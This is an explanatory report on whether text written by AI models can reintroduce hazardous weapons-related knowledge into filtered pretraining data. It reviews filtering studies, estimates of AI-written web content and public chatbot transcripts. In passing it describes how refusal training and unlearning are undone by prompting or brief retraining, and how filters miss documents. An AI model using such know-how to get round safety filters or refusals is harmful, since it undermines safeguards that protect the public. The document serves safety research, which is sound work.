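# Text written by AI models as a route for hazardous knowledge into filtered training data

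## What does filtering training data achieve, and how could other models' text undo it?

Some developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, filter their pretraining data as a safety measure. Before training begins, they search the text they have collected for hazardous knowledge and delete the documents that contain it. Hazardous knowledge here means technical information that could materially help someone build a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack. A model should be unable to repeat a fact that never appeared in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, calls filtering effective against some undesired capabilities.

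Text written by other models could undo some of this filtering. Language models write a growing share of the web, and many of their developers applied no such filter. Later collections of web text include what those models wrote. If one of them wrote down some of the knowledge that a filter had removed, and another developer collected the page, the knowledge could come back in different words. No published study seems to have followed that route from end to end, so any judgement of it has to rest on evidence about the separate steps, some of it measured and some of it analogy or estimate.

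### From web pages to a trained model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets them. The developer splits a very large body of text, the corpus, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds it to the model. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training software adjusts the parameters to raise the probability p of the token that actually came next (formally, to lower the average of −log p). Knowing some pharmacology helps predict the next word of a pharmacology textbook, so over hundreds of billions of tokens the model learns many facts. A much shorter stage, post-training, then turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them.

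Most of the corpus usually comes from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive, uses software that follows links and saves pages, which it releases in dated batches called snapshots. Raw snapshots contain a lot of menu text, spam and duplicates. Corpus builders extract the running text, keep the languages they want and delete duplicates. They then run a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page for usefulness as training text, and remove pages that score below a threshold. A hazard filter, the set of keyword lists and classifiers used to find hazardous text, is another filtering step in this process.

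*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed public study of hazard filtering, started from 409,935,485 web documents. Nobody can read that many, so software that takes little compute to run selects almost all of the text a model learns from.

### Why delete the text when a model can learn to refuse?

Developers can block dangerous requests with classifiers around the finished model, change the model after pretraining, or intervene during pretraining so that the capability never develops (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). Refusal training, which happens after pretraining, rewards the model for declining dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in place. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more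 or less indiscriminately and that post-training only draws them out in a usable form. A cleverly worded prompt or a little further training on the right examples can therefore bring back a suppressed capability.

Unlearning, which edits a finished model to damage particular knowledge, has not done much better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that attackers have repeatedly undone it within dozens of retraining steps, and that the best method lasted several hundred steps in outside testing.

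A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor requests. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, cannot do this or recall the copies. Filtering appeals most for open-weight models because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts it, "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". This argument holds as long as the model never learned the capability, but text written by other models in its training data may have taught it.

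Filtering has two limits even when no hazardous text leaks through. First, a filtered model can still use knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and found that their filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Second, filtering seems to work better for removing facts than for changing behavior. Studies that filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models sometimes resisted hostile prompts less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the reason is that a model can be rude without any precise knowledge, whereas it can learn a technical fact only from a small subset of documents.

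### What the Deep Ignorance filter removed, and what the models lost

The team, mostly from the non-profit lab EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, first posted the study in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Its target was "biothreat proxy knowledge", biology that is closely related to weapons work but safe to publish.

The first of the filter's two stages is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. To make it, the researchers gave a language model 15,231 research papers on sensitive biology, had it pick out terms unlikely to occur in general writing, and asked it to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They then counted each term's occurrences in the sensitive papers and in general biology papers, and kept the term only if at least 40% were in the sensitive papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms skips the second stage and goes into the corpus.

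A document with two or more goes to the second stage, a classifier that estimates how likely it is to contain proxy knowledge. The researchers trained this classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. The original labelled documents were mostly research papers, so they added versions of the papers that a model had rewritten as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, along with ordinary web pages that a larger model had labelled. The whole pipeline used less than 1% as much computation as training the language model.

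In tests, the blocklist alone missed about 2% of the target documents (its miss rate). Between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged, depending on the test set, were harmless by the study's labels. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their "strong" filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34 million pages. When they also ran the classifier and deleted only documents it rated more likely than not to be proxy material, the share fell to 0.94%. By that measure, almost nine in ten of the pages the strong filter deleted were probably harmless.

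By the same figures, if about 4 million pages really carried proxy knowledge and the filter missed 2% of them, roughly 80,000 remained in the corpus. The true number could be much higher, because the test documents were mostly papers and rewritten papers, and the open web is more varied.

The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by a final stage of 50 billion tokens rich in scientific papers and question-and-answer material. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text, adding more text to the filtered sets so that every model trained on the same amount.

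| Filter in main stage / final stage | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, without options shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist / blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist / blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Both stages / both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Both stages / blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

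Random guessing scores 25% on both proxy tests. The filtered models did no better than that, or barely better, when they couldn't see the answer options. When they could, they still beat chance, but by less than the unfiltered models did. Filtering barely changed general ability. The apparent gain in the third row comes almost entirely from one reading-comprehension test, so it is safer to conclude that there was no measurable loss. The strong filter did lower scores on a broad exam of academic subjects by 1.7 percentage points.

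These results rely on a proxy benchmark, a test of knowledge related to weapons work that researchers can publish safely. The benchmark, WMDP-Bio, consists of four-option questions that specialists wrote on subjects such as virology, genetic engineering and the history of biological weapons. A model can beat random guessing on it without knowing the material. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues excluded those 405 questions from the multiple-choice column. For the other column, they had the model assign a probability to each answer separately, so that it could not compare the options.

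The benchmark measures recall of published facts, not whether a model can plan an experiment, rescue one that has failed, work with images or use software tools. O'Brien and colleagues say that it does not evaluate biorisk capability directly. The blocklist also came from the same collection of papers as the benchmark's questions, so the test favours the filter. The models were deliberately weak, and the team stopped once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full benchmark. The study shows that deletion can keep a body of specialised facts out of a modest model, but applying that result to a system hundreds of times larger requires extrapolation.

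### Which developers say that they filter

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score every document in a corpus for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons content, deleted those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models with and without the deletion. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The reported 33% reduction is in the margin above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. By the same measure, the Deep Ignorance blocklist cut the margin by about 42% in multiple choice and eliminated it when the options were hidden. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on general knowledge, code, prose, or school and college chemistry and biology.

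They tested six candidate classifiers on documents written by a model. A large model with written instructions came first, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. But when they added it to the real filter as a second check, the trained model's performance on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web documents differ from the artificial ones used to rank the classifiers.

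Chen and colleagues do not name any released Claude model whose training data went through their filter. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in 2026, mentions data cleaning and filtering "including deduplication and classification" but gives no amounts.

OpenAI is more specific about gpt-oss, its open-weight release of August 2025. The model card says that the company filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, adds that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The filter seems to have achieved little, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites OpenAI's own tests as a case where one implementation of filtering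 was ineffective. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing every page with two suspicious terms, but without the amounts of data involved, outsiders can't tell whether that explains the difference.

Other statements are vaguer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes "rigorous filtering" and names personal information and sexual content as its targets. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents another new language model, describes removing personal data and explicit material and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs use basic filtering, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues, who reviewed a similar set of documents, found that no developer says precisely what it filtered, how, how much, or how it checked the result. O'Brien's co-author Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told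 Fortune (2025) that the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

The public evidence that filtering works comes from small research models, and the public claims to use it include almost no numbers. Nobody can estimate how much knowledge returns to a corpus through other models' text without knowing how much filtering removed.

### Can anyone cut hazardous biology out of biology?

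The main objection to filtering is that the same facts serve vaccine research and weapons work. Removing only the plainly dangerous pages may leave a capable model enough to work out the rest, while removing all related material produces a model that is poor at medicine. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) measured this overlap in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model the WMDP-Bio questions and a set of ordinary virology exam questions, recorded its internal state just before each answer, and plotted the states on a plane. About 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. When they trained the model to refuse hazardous questions, it also refused 97 of the 166 virology questions.

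Their remedy is to keep the hazardous text but put a special token before each hazardous sentence during further pretraining. The model then learns to give the hazardous answer when the token is present and to refuse when it is absent. The deployed service never supplies the token. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers, while the model kept 93% of its score on general subjects. Refusals of virology questions dropped from 97 to 33.

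The overlap is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems, because it concerns exam questions inside one model. A filter sorts documents, which are longer and carry more clues, and it can tolerate mistakes because a developer can replace deleted pages with harmless ones from the same field. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in ordinary chemistry and biology at the threshold they chose. Marking also depends on the provider keeping the parameters private, as Lee and colleagues state. Anyone who had the parameters would also have the knowledge.

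Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from training data, where others remove whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject to preserve, in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They chose this approach partly because GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had learned some basic French from fragments of French in English pages. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens harmed biology less than removing documents. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training compute used for the largest token-filtered model to predict medical text equally well. For document removal, the figure was about 1/30. Token removal still harmed biology slightly, and medicine, a vast subject, may be easier to isolate than a few dangerous procedures.

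Some evidence supports that last worry. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from the studies so far that filtering out whole scientific domains can give durable protection, while filtering niche topics does not. It lists cybersecurity, where attack and defence draw on the same skills, as an open question. Filtering can therefore still work, but the filter has to be broad, which means losing some useful science. That loss is easiest to justify for open-weight models, which have no second line of defence. For a company that controls access, it may outweigh the gain in safety.

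*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the tools that delete weapons text can delete unwelcome history just as well. It adds that whoever filters or manipulates public data can indirectly shape other developers' models without those developers knowing. People who add text to the web can shape models in the same way without intending to.

### The route back in

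For removed knowledge to return through text written by models, six things have to happen.

1. A source model, the model that writes the text, holds hazardous knowledge.
2. It writes some of that knowledge down in response to a request.
3. Someone publishes the result on an open web page.
4. A crawl collects the page.
5. The page passes both the quality classifier and the hazard filter.
6. A new model, trained on the filtered corpus, learns the knowledge from it.

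A hazardous page reaches the new model only if no step in the route fails, but with enough pages, some can still get through. Suppose a crawl collects H hazardous pages written by models, the quality classifier keeps a share q of them, and the hazard filter misses a share m of those. Then H × q × m pages reach the new model. H is unknown and may be growing, so a small m doesn't guarantee that few pages get through.

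The evidence is strongest for the first step of the route, in which a model has the knowledge that filtering is meant to remove and will write it out. Lee and colleagues used five open-weight models from three families, which scored between 64.6% and 79.2% on WMDP-Bio before any intervention. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model scored far lower, at 52.8% on the full benchmark. When the researchers removed the answer options and had one of the five models answer in its own words, it refused 0.5% of the questions. WMDP-Bio tests proxy knowledge, so it is an inference that these models also have actual weapons knowledge, but there is no obvious reason why a model trained on unfiltered scientific literature would have one without the other.

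People can publish hazardous information without meaning harm. They post study notes, summaries and explanations that a chatbot wrote for them, and someone who needed the explanation may not know enough to notice that a paragraph of it is sensitive.

Web crawlers save pages whether a person or an AI model wrote them, so the amount of AI-written text in a corpus depends largely on when the crawl took place. Deep Ignorance (O'Brien et al.) used a web corpus called DCLM, which draws on pages that Common Crawl collected before 2023, when few people had access to a capable chatbot. It therefore measured how well a filter works on web text written almost entirely by people. Whether the filter works as well on a 2026 snapshot is untested.

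The Deep Ignorance models stayed largely ignorant through 300 million tokens of deliberate retraining on proxy papers, so a small number of pages should teach a model of that size little. But O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the sensitive papers with false content, hoping that wrong beliefs would protect better than ignorance. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' benchmark scores. The researchers suspect that biology-flavoured text taught the models to guess better on the test. If so, a higher score after training on model-written text need not reflect real knowledge.

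Developers also train on other models' output on purpose, which is a different case and now routine. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among its training sources. Beam's developers trained a teacher specialised in safety from their own pretrained checkpoint, then merged its abilities with those of a second teacher into the final model. Hazardous knowledge could travel this way too, perhaps in greater concentration, but the developer knows which model wrote the text, can inspect all of it before use, and can pick a teacher that lacks the knowledge. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment of that kind, in which researchers ran an unlearning procedure on one model and trained a new model on its outputs. The new model's results matched those of a model trained only on harmless data. Someone building a web corpus can do none of this, because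 a crawled page seldom carries a reliable record of which model wrote it.

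## How much of the web, and of recent crawls, is written by models?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about a quarter of the pages with readable text in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contain text that a language model wrote or edited. Other recent studies give 10%, 35% or 50%, mainly because each team counted different pages. The choice of pages matters for filtering because a developer who downloads a new snapshot gets a particular mix of old and new pages.

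### How the largest study counted

Visokay and colleagues drew 5,118,347 pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated between January 2019 and August 2026. From each snapshot they sampled up to 20,000 domains (registered web addresses), including useful numbers of both well-known and obscure sites, and took random pages from each domain. They weighted the results to match the whole snapshot. They counted only pages from which software could extract at least 500 characters of running text, or about 80 English words, which excludes 42% of the pages that Common Crawl saved.

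The team used two detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They scored every page with Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples of human, edited and generated writing. They used Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, only on the pages that contained English.

After correcting for the detectors' mistakes, the team estimated that 23.6% of eligible pages in August 2026 contained model-written or model-edited text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share barely changed before early 2023, then rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

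### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector flags some human writing by mistake, and the share of human-written documents that it wrongly flags is its false-positive rate. It also catches only part of the model-written text, and the share that it catches is its sensitivity. If p is the true share of model-written pages (the prevalence), the share of pages that the detector flags is

flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

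Solving for p gives a standard adjustment known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Visokay and colleagues measured Open Pangram's false-positive rate on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when models had written very little of the web. The detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages. Pangram 4, a stronger commercial detector, flagged only two of the 20,100 old pages the team ran it on, so Open Pangram's flags on that material were almost certainly errors. To measure sensitivity, the team used collections of text whose origin is known. In one of these, Open Pangram caught 72% of the English text that models had written in full.

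Suppose, for illustration, that the detector flags 26.6% of English pages. The corrected share is then (26.6 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or about 33%. This is higher than the flag rate because, at these rates, the detector misses about three times as many model-written pages as it wrongly flags human-written ones.

The estimated share of model-written pages depends heavily on the detector's sensitivity. In the study's full statistical model, error rates vary with language and page type and can change once after 2021. The published fit implies a sensitivity of roughly 93% for recent English pages, compared with 72% in the example. At 93%, a flag rate of 26.6% would mean that only 25% of pages were model-written. The study's estimate for English-only pages is 32.8%, so the detector probably flagged about a third of them, and the correction probably changed that number very little.

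The narrow interval around 23.6% leaves out some of the uncertainty. A rise in flagged pages after 2021 could mean that models are writing more of the web, or that the detector is making more mistakes on human pages, for example because site templates have changed. The data can't fully separate the two. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the error rates changed once and then stayed constant. Fifteen versions of their model that make this assumption and let the share of model-written pages change over time gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. When they let the false-positive rate drift gradually in a small pilot, the estimate for the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%.

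The Binoculars detector performed close to chance on ordinary web pages, and it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. The estimate therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram.

### Which pages models write

The average hides large differences between kinds of page, shown here as Visokay and colleagues estimated them for August 2026.

| Kind of page | Share with model-written or model-edited text |
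|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% |

The model-written share is higher among English pages and is growing faster there, by 10.8 percentage points a year from January 2025, against 4.8 for pages with no English. The non-English estimate is the least certain in the table. Open Pangram detected only 36% of the model-written text in a multilingual test set, and the languages in that set cover fewer than half of the non-English pages in the sample. Under different statistical assumptions, the non-English estimate ranged from about 13% to 18%, while the English estimate stayed within about a point of 33%.

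The last two rows use PageRank, a score that rises when many well-linked sites link to a domain. The most-linked group contains about 900 domains, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The least-linked domains include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two least-linked of the six groups hold 70.5% of eligible pages and account for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021.

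These gaps don't fully explain one another. When the team gave .com and .gov pages the same mix of languages, lengths and link scores, the gap between them shrank only from 23.6 points to 18.9. For .gov and .edu, though, this adjustment relies on the model's predictions for many combinations of features that rarely occur on those sites.

### Why other studies report 10%, 35% and 50%

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the detector Open Pangram on 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of model authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

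In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages. They sampled by the month in which the Archive first saved each page, from August 2022 to May 2025, and took at most one page from each site. By mid-2025, a commercial Pangram detector classed about 35% of new pages as written by a model or with its help.

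The highest figure comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) averages the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl. The model-written share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and about 50% by early 2025, and has stayed there since. Graphite sells help with search traffic, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it published its classifications. An earlier version, reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), used 65,000 pages and a single detector and found the same plateau. Axios also cites a 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency, which included an estimate that models would generate 90% of online content by 2026, far above the later measurements.

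| Study | Pages counted | Model-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in the same snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages that the Internet Archive first saved in mid-2025 | About 35% |
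| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | About 50% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the age of the pages counted. A snapshot contains many pages that haven't changed since before ChatGPT, so the model-written share is lower among all pages than among new ones. That is why one team found 10% for all pages and 35% for new ones in the same snapshot.

The estimates also depend on the type of page sampled. Graphite kept only pages with a machine-readable label marking them as articles, a publication date and at least 100 words. Companies publish many such pages to attract visitors from search engines, and a model can write them cheaply. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, and they aren't a random subset. Dolezal and colleagues judged each page by its longest paragraph and took at most one page per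 site, which gives small sites a lot of weight. Visokay and colleagues found the most model-written text on small sites. The two 35% figures describe different kinds of page about a year apart, so they agree less closely than they seem to.

The teams also set different cut-offs. Graphite generally required that most of an article be model-written. The Pew team counted any page that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated), so a page with a moderate amount of model editing could qualify. Only Visokay and colleagues corrected for both missed pages and false alarms. The lack of correction matters little for Graphite, whose detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and, on average, missed fewer than 2% of test articles that the company generated with three recent models. Model drafts that people have edited may be harder to detect,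 and Graphite did not test for that.

All four teams used a Pangram product, alone or alongside other detectors. If Pangram's detectors all miss the same kinds of AI-written text, that would affect all four studies.

Graphite's plateau and the faster growth in Common Crawl can both be real. Half of new articles are model-written, compared with a smaller share of old pages, so the overall share rises as new pages replace old ones. That growth should slow as the overall share approaches half, so the recent acceleration may mean that other kinds of page, such as shop and company pages, have been catching up with articles.

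The studies' estimates can also be checked against one another, because the model-written share of all pages is roughly the share of pages written since ChatGPT's release multiplied by the model-written share among those pages. If half of recent English pages were model-written, a total of 32.8% would require about two-thirds of the English pages in the snapshot to be new or rewritten since November 2022, which is possible. If only 35% of recent pages were model-written, about 94% of the pages would have to be recent, which is hard to believe. Either 32.8% is somewhat too high, or the 35% figures for new pages are too low for the kind of text Visokay and colleagues examined.

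### Can 10% and 32.8% both describe English pages?

The widest gap between estimates is from two studies that used the same archive and the same open detector, one month apart. Bestvater and colleagues put the model-written share at 10% of English pages in July 2026, and Visokay and colleagues put it at 32.8% of English-only pages in August. At the growth rate of 2025 and 2026, one month explains less than one percentage point of the difference.

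Detector error does not explain the difference either. Pew did not correct its 10% figure, but its method flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false positive rate, the formula gives a corrected figure of about 13% if the detector's sensitivity is 72%, and still 10% if it is 93%.

The two estimates differ mainly because the teams chose different pages and text. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other surrounding material, then dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters left. The Pew team used all the body text on a page, which can include menus and footers, and did not describe a minimum length. Many of the pages that Visokay and colleagues excluded are short or mostly navigation, and they lower Pew's average. If 58% of English pages pass the length test, the same share as for pages in general, and the rest contain no model-written text, then 32.8% of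 eligible pages is about 19% of all English pages.

Visokay and colleagues estimated that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if it were run on all of them without extracting the main text. They write that this range includes the Pew figure, but that figure is 10%, which is below the range, so a gap of 3 to 9 points remains unexplained.

A stricter cut-off in the Pew study might account for some of the remainder. The Pew researchers chose their threshold to match a commercial version of Pangram, and their method wrongly flagged about 1% of old pages, compared with 4.5% for the other team's. The teams may also have defined English pages differently. Visokay and colleagues separated English-only pages from those that mix English with another language, whereas the Pew researchers mention only English-language pages. Neither team ran the other's method on its own sample,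 which would have shown how much each difference matters.

The higher figure is probably the better estimate for a training corpus, because corpus builders also discard pages with little running text. The 10% figure better describes a page picked at random from everything Common Crawl saves.

### From pages to training tokens

Neither figure measures the share of a corpus's text that models wrote, because a 3,000-word page supplies far more training tokens than a 100-word page.

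In the August 2026 snapshot, Visokay and colleagues found model-written text on 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words and on about 15% to 17% of shorter pages. The long pages make up just over half of eligible pages but hold most of the words. Pages with model-written text make up 24% of eligible pages, but they would hold about 28% of the words if long, medium and short pages averaged 1,000, 220 and 100 words (lengths assumed here for illustration).

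Models wrote fewer words than flagged pages contain, because a page counts as model-written even if a model only edited it, and some of its words may still be a person's. In tests on essays and scientific texts co-written by people and models, the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which the model had produced less than a quarter of the text.

Corpus builders also combine snapshots. Published growth rates imply that a corpus drawn equally from every snapshot since 2019 would have model-written text on only about 6% of its pages, because most of those snapshots predate the rise. A corpus built from the newest snapshot alone would have four times that share. Developers then add books, code and scientific papers, which change the proportions again, and quality classifiers may favour either human or model writing.

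Dolezal and colleagues compared the meaning of web pages using a model that turns text into numbers. They found that model-written pages were on average 33% more similar to each other than human-written pages were. A given number of model-written pages may therefore contain fewer distinct ideas than the same number of human-written pages.

Common Crawl has averaged about 1.59 billion eligible pages per snapshot since 2019. If the August 2026 snapshot was of average size, about 375 million of its pages contain model-written or model-edited text, close to the 410 million documents in the entire corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered. The number of these pages that contain hazardous knowledge is unknown.

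### What the low rates on .edu and .gov pages mean for technical text

Hazardous knowledge is mostly technical, and most of the growth in model-written text has been on sites with little reason to publish technical material, such as those of hair salons and roofing contractors. Universities and government agencies publish far more technical material, but models have written a much smaller share of that material.

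Visokay and colleagues put the share at about 6% on .edu and .gov pages. Bestvater and colleagues found about 1% on both in the first half of 2026, but that figure rests on only about 16 flagged .edu pages and 5 flagged .gov pages. It is also not far above the 0.2% to 0.6% they usually found on such sites before ChatGPT's release, when every flag was probably a mistake. By either estimate, applying the average for the whole web to institutional pages would overstate their share of model-written text several times over.

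A web address is a poor guide to a page's subject, however. A university site contains course listings, news and staff pages as well as research, and technical explanations also appear on .com and .org sites, where models write much more of the text. The model-written share on .edu pages has also risen, from 2.1% in early 2024 to 6.1% in August 2026.

In August 2026, the share of technical pages in English written by models could plausibly be anywhere from about 6%, if these pages resemble university sites, to about 33%, if they resemble English pages in general. This is an estimate by analogy, because none of the four teams sorted its pages by subject, so the share among pages on biology, chemistry or computer security has not been measured.

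## Where does model-written text on hazardous subjects appear in public?

A chatbot's answer can enter another developer's training data only if someone puts it where a crawler or corpus builder can get it. Journalists and researchers have counted the model-written text in some of these places, such as shared chatbot conversations and an encyclopedia written by a model, but none of the counts separates hazardous text from the rest. For other places, such as code repositories and extremist material, there is little evidence. Each kind of place can still be assessed on whether crawlers can reach it, whether its text is likely to contain technical detail or only to discuss a dangerous subject, and whether the same information would be online without a language model.

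### What models refuse and what people publish

Developers train most widely used chatbots to refuse openly hazardous requests, so refusal is the first barrier on this route. A published refusal contains no hazardous knowledge for a filter to remove.

Most of the chatbot conversations that people publish are also ordinary. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. A language model sorted the users' messages by purpose and classed 39.6% as seeking information and 12.4% as seeking technical help. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' turns as toxic, ranging from 1.8% on Perplexity to 6.3% on Grok, and a second tool flagged 1.6%. These toxicity rates are poor measures of hazardous knowledge because they include insults and may miss a polite explanation of a dangerous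 procedure.

People may also share milder conversations than the ones they have in private. The figure comparable to 3.2% is 5.18% in WildChat, a collection of chats that people let researchers publish in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The two collections cover different chatbots and periods, though, so the gap may have other causes.

Refusal blocks only requests that look dangerous, so a student who asks for an explanation of a virology paper will usually get one. Some models also refuse very little, like the open-weight model Lee and colleagues tested, which answered almost every WMDP-Bio question, and people have retrained others until they stopped refusing. Refusal is therefore a weaker barrier than the best-known chatbots suggest.

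### What can a crawler reach?

Site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to skip. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its crawler stops visiting a site that blocks it and normally keeps only a random subset of the pages on any site. Greg Lindahl, replying for Common Crawl to Nayak's (2025) *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, wrote that the crawler always obeys robots.txt and never tries to log in. It therefore cannot reach private messages, members-only forums or most chatbot histories.

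Most sites allow Common Crawl's crawler. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of the top million websites disallowed it in August and September 2025. Blocking it seems to work. In a sample of Slovak sites in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), 2.75% of the sites missing from Common Crawl's lists blocked the crawler, compared with 0.35% of the sites on them. Some of that 0.35% may have added the block after the crawler had already visited.

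Careless or low-quality sites may be more open to crawlers than reputable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a valid robots.txt file on 96.4% of reputable news sites and 73.8% of misinformation sites. A site without the file places no limits on crawlers, although many sites that have one don't block them either. Sites that mass-produce articles with a model may resemble the misinformation sites, but this is only an analogy.

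All of this describes one crawler. Some AI companies run their own, and robots.txt restrains only the operators who choose to respect it.

### Shared chatbot conversations

Several chatbots have a share button that copies a conversation to a web page the user can link to. In the summer of 2025, journalists found that search engines had listed large numbers of these pages. Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that OpenAI had offered users an option to make shared ChatGPT conversations searchable and then withdrawn it, calling it a "short-lived experiment". Weeks later, shared conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, also turned up in search results. Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* that the shared links went onto Grok's website automatically and users saw no warning.

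Shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude appeared in search results in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*). TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* and IBTimes UK's *Claude AI-Shared Erotic Role-Play and Legal Advice Surfaced on Google* give partial counts. The Internet Archive holds copies of chats with several chatbots, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats*.

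| Chatbot | Conversations | Where they were visible | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 4,500 | Google, 2025 | Nolan, August 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Almost 100,000 | Google, 2025 | Nolan, July 2026 |
| Grok | Over 370,000 | Search engines, 2025 | Nolan, August 2025 |
| Claude | At least 200 | Google, July 2026 | TechSpot |
| Claude | About 612 | Bing, July 2026 | IBTimes UK |
| Several | Over 130,000 | Internet Archive | 404 Media |

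The two ChatGPT figures differ by a factor of more than 20, and the later article doesn't explain why. Every number in the table is a count of what somebody found, so the true totals could be higher. The rows also overlap, because an archived conversation may have appeared in a search engine too.

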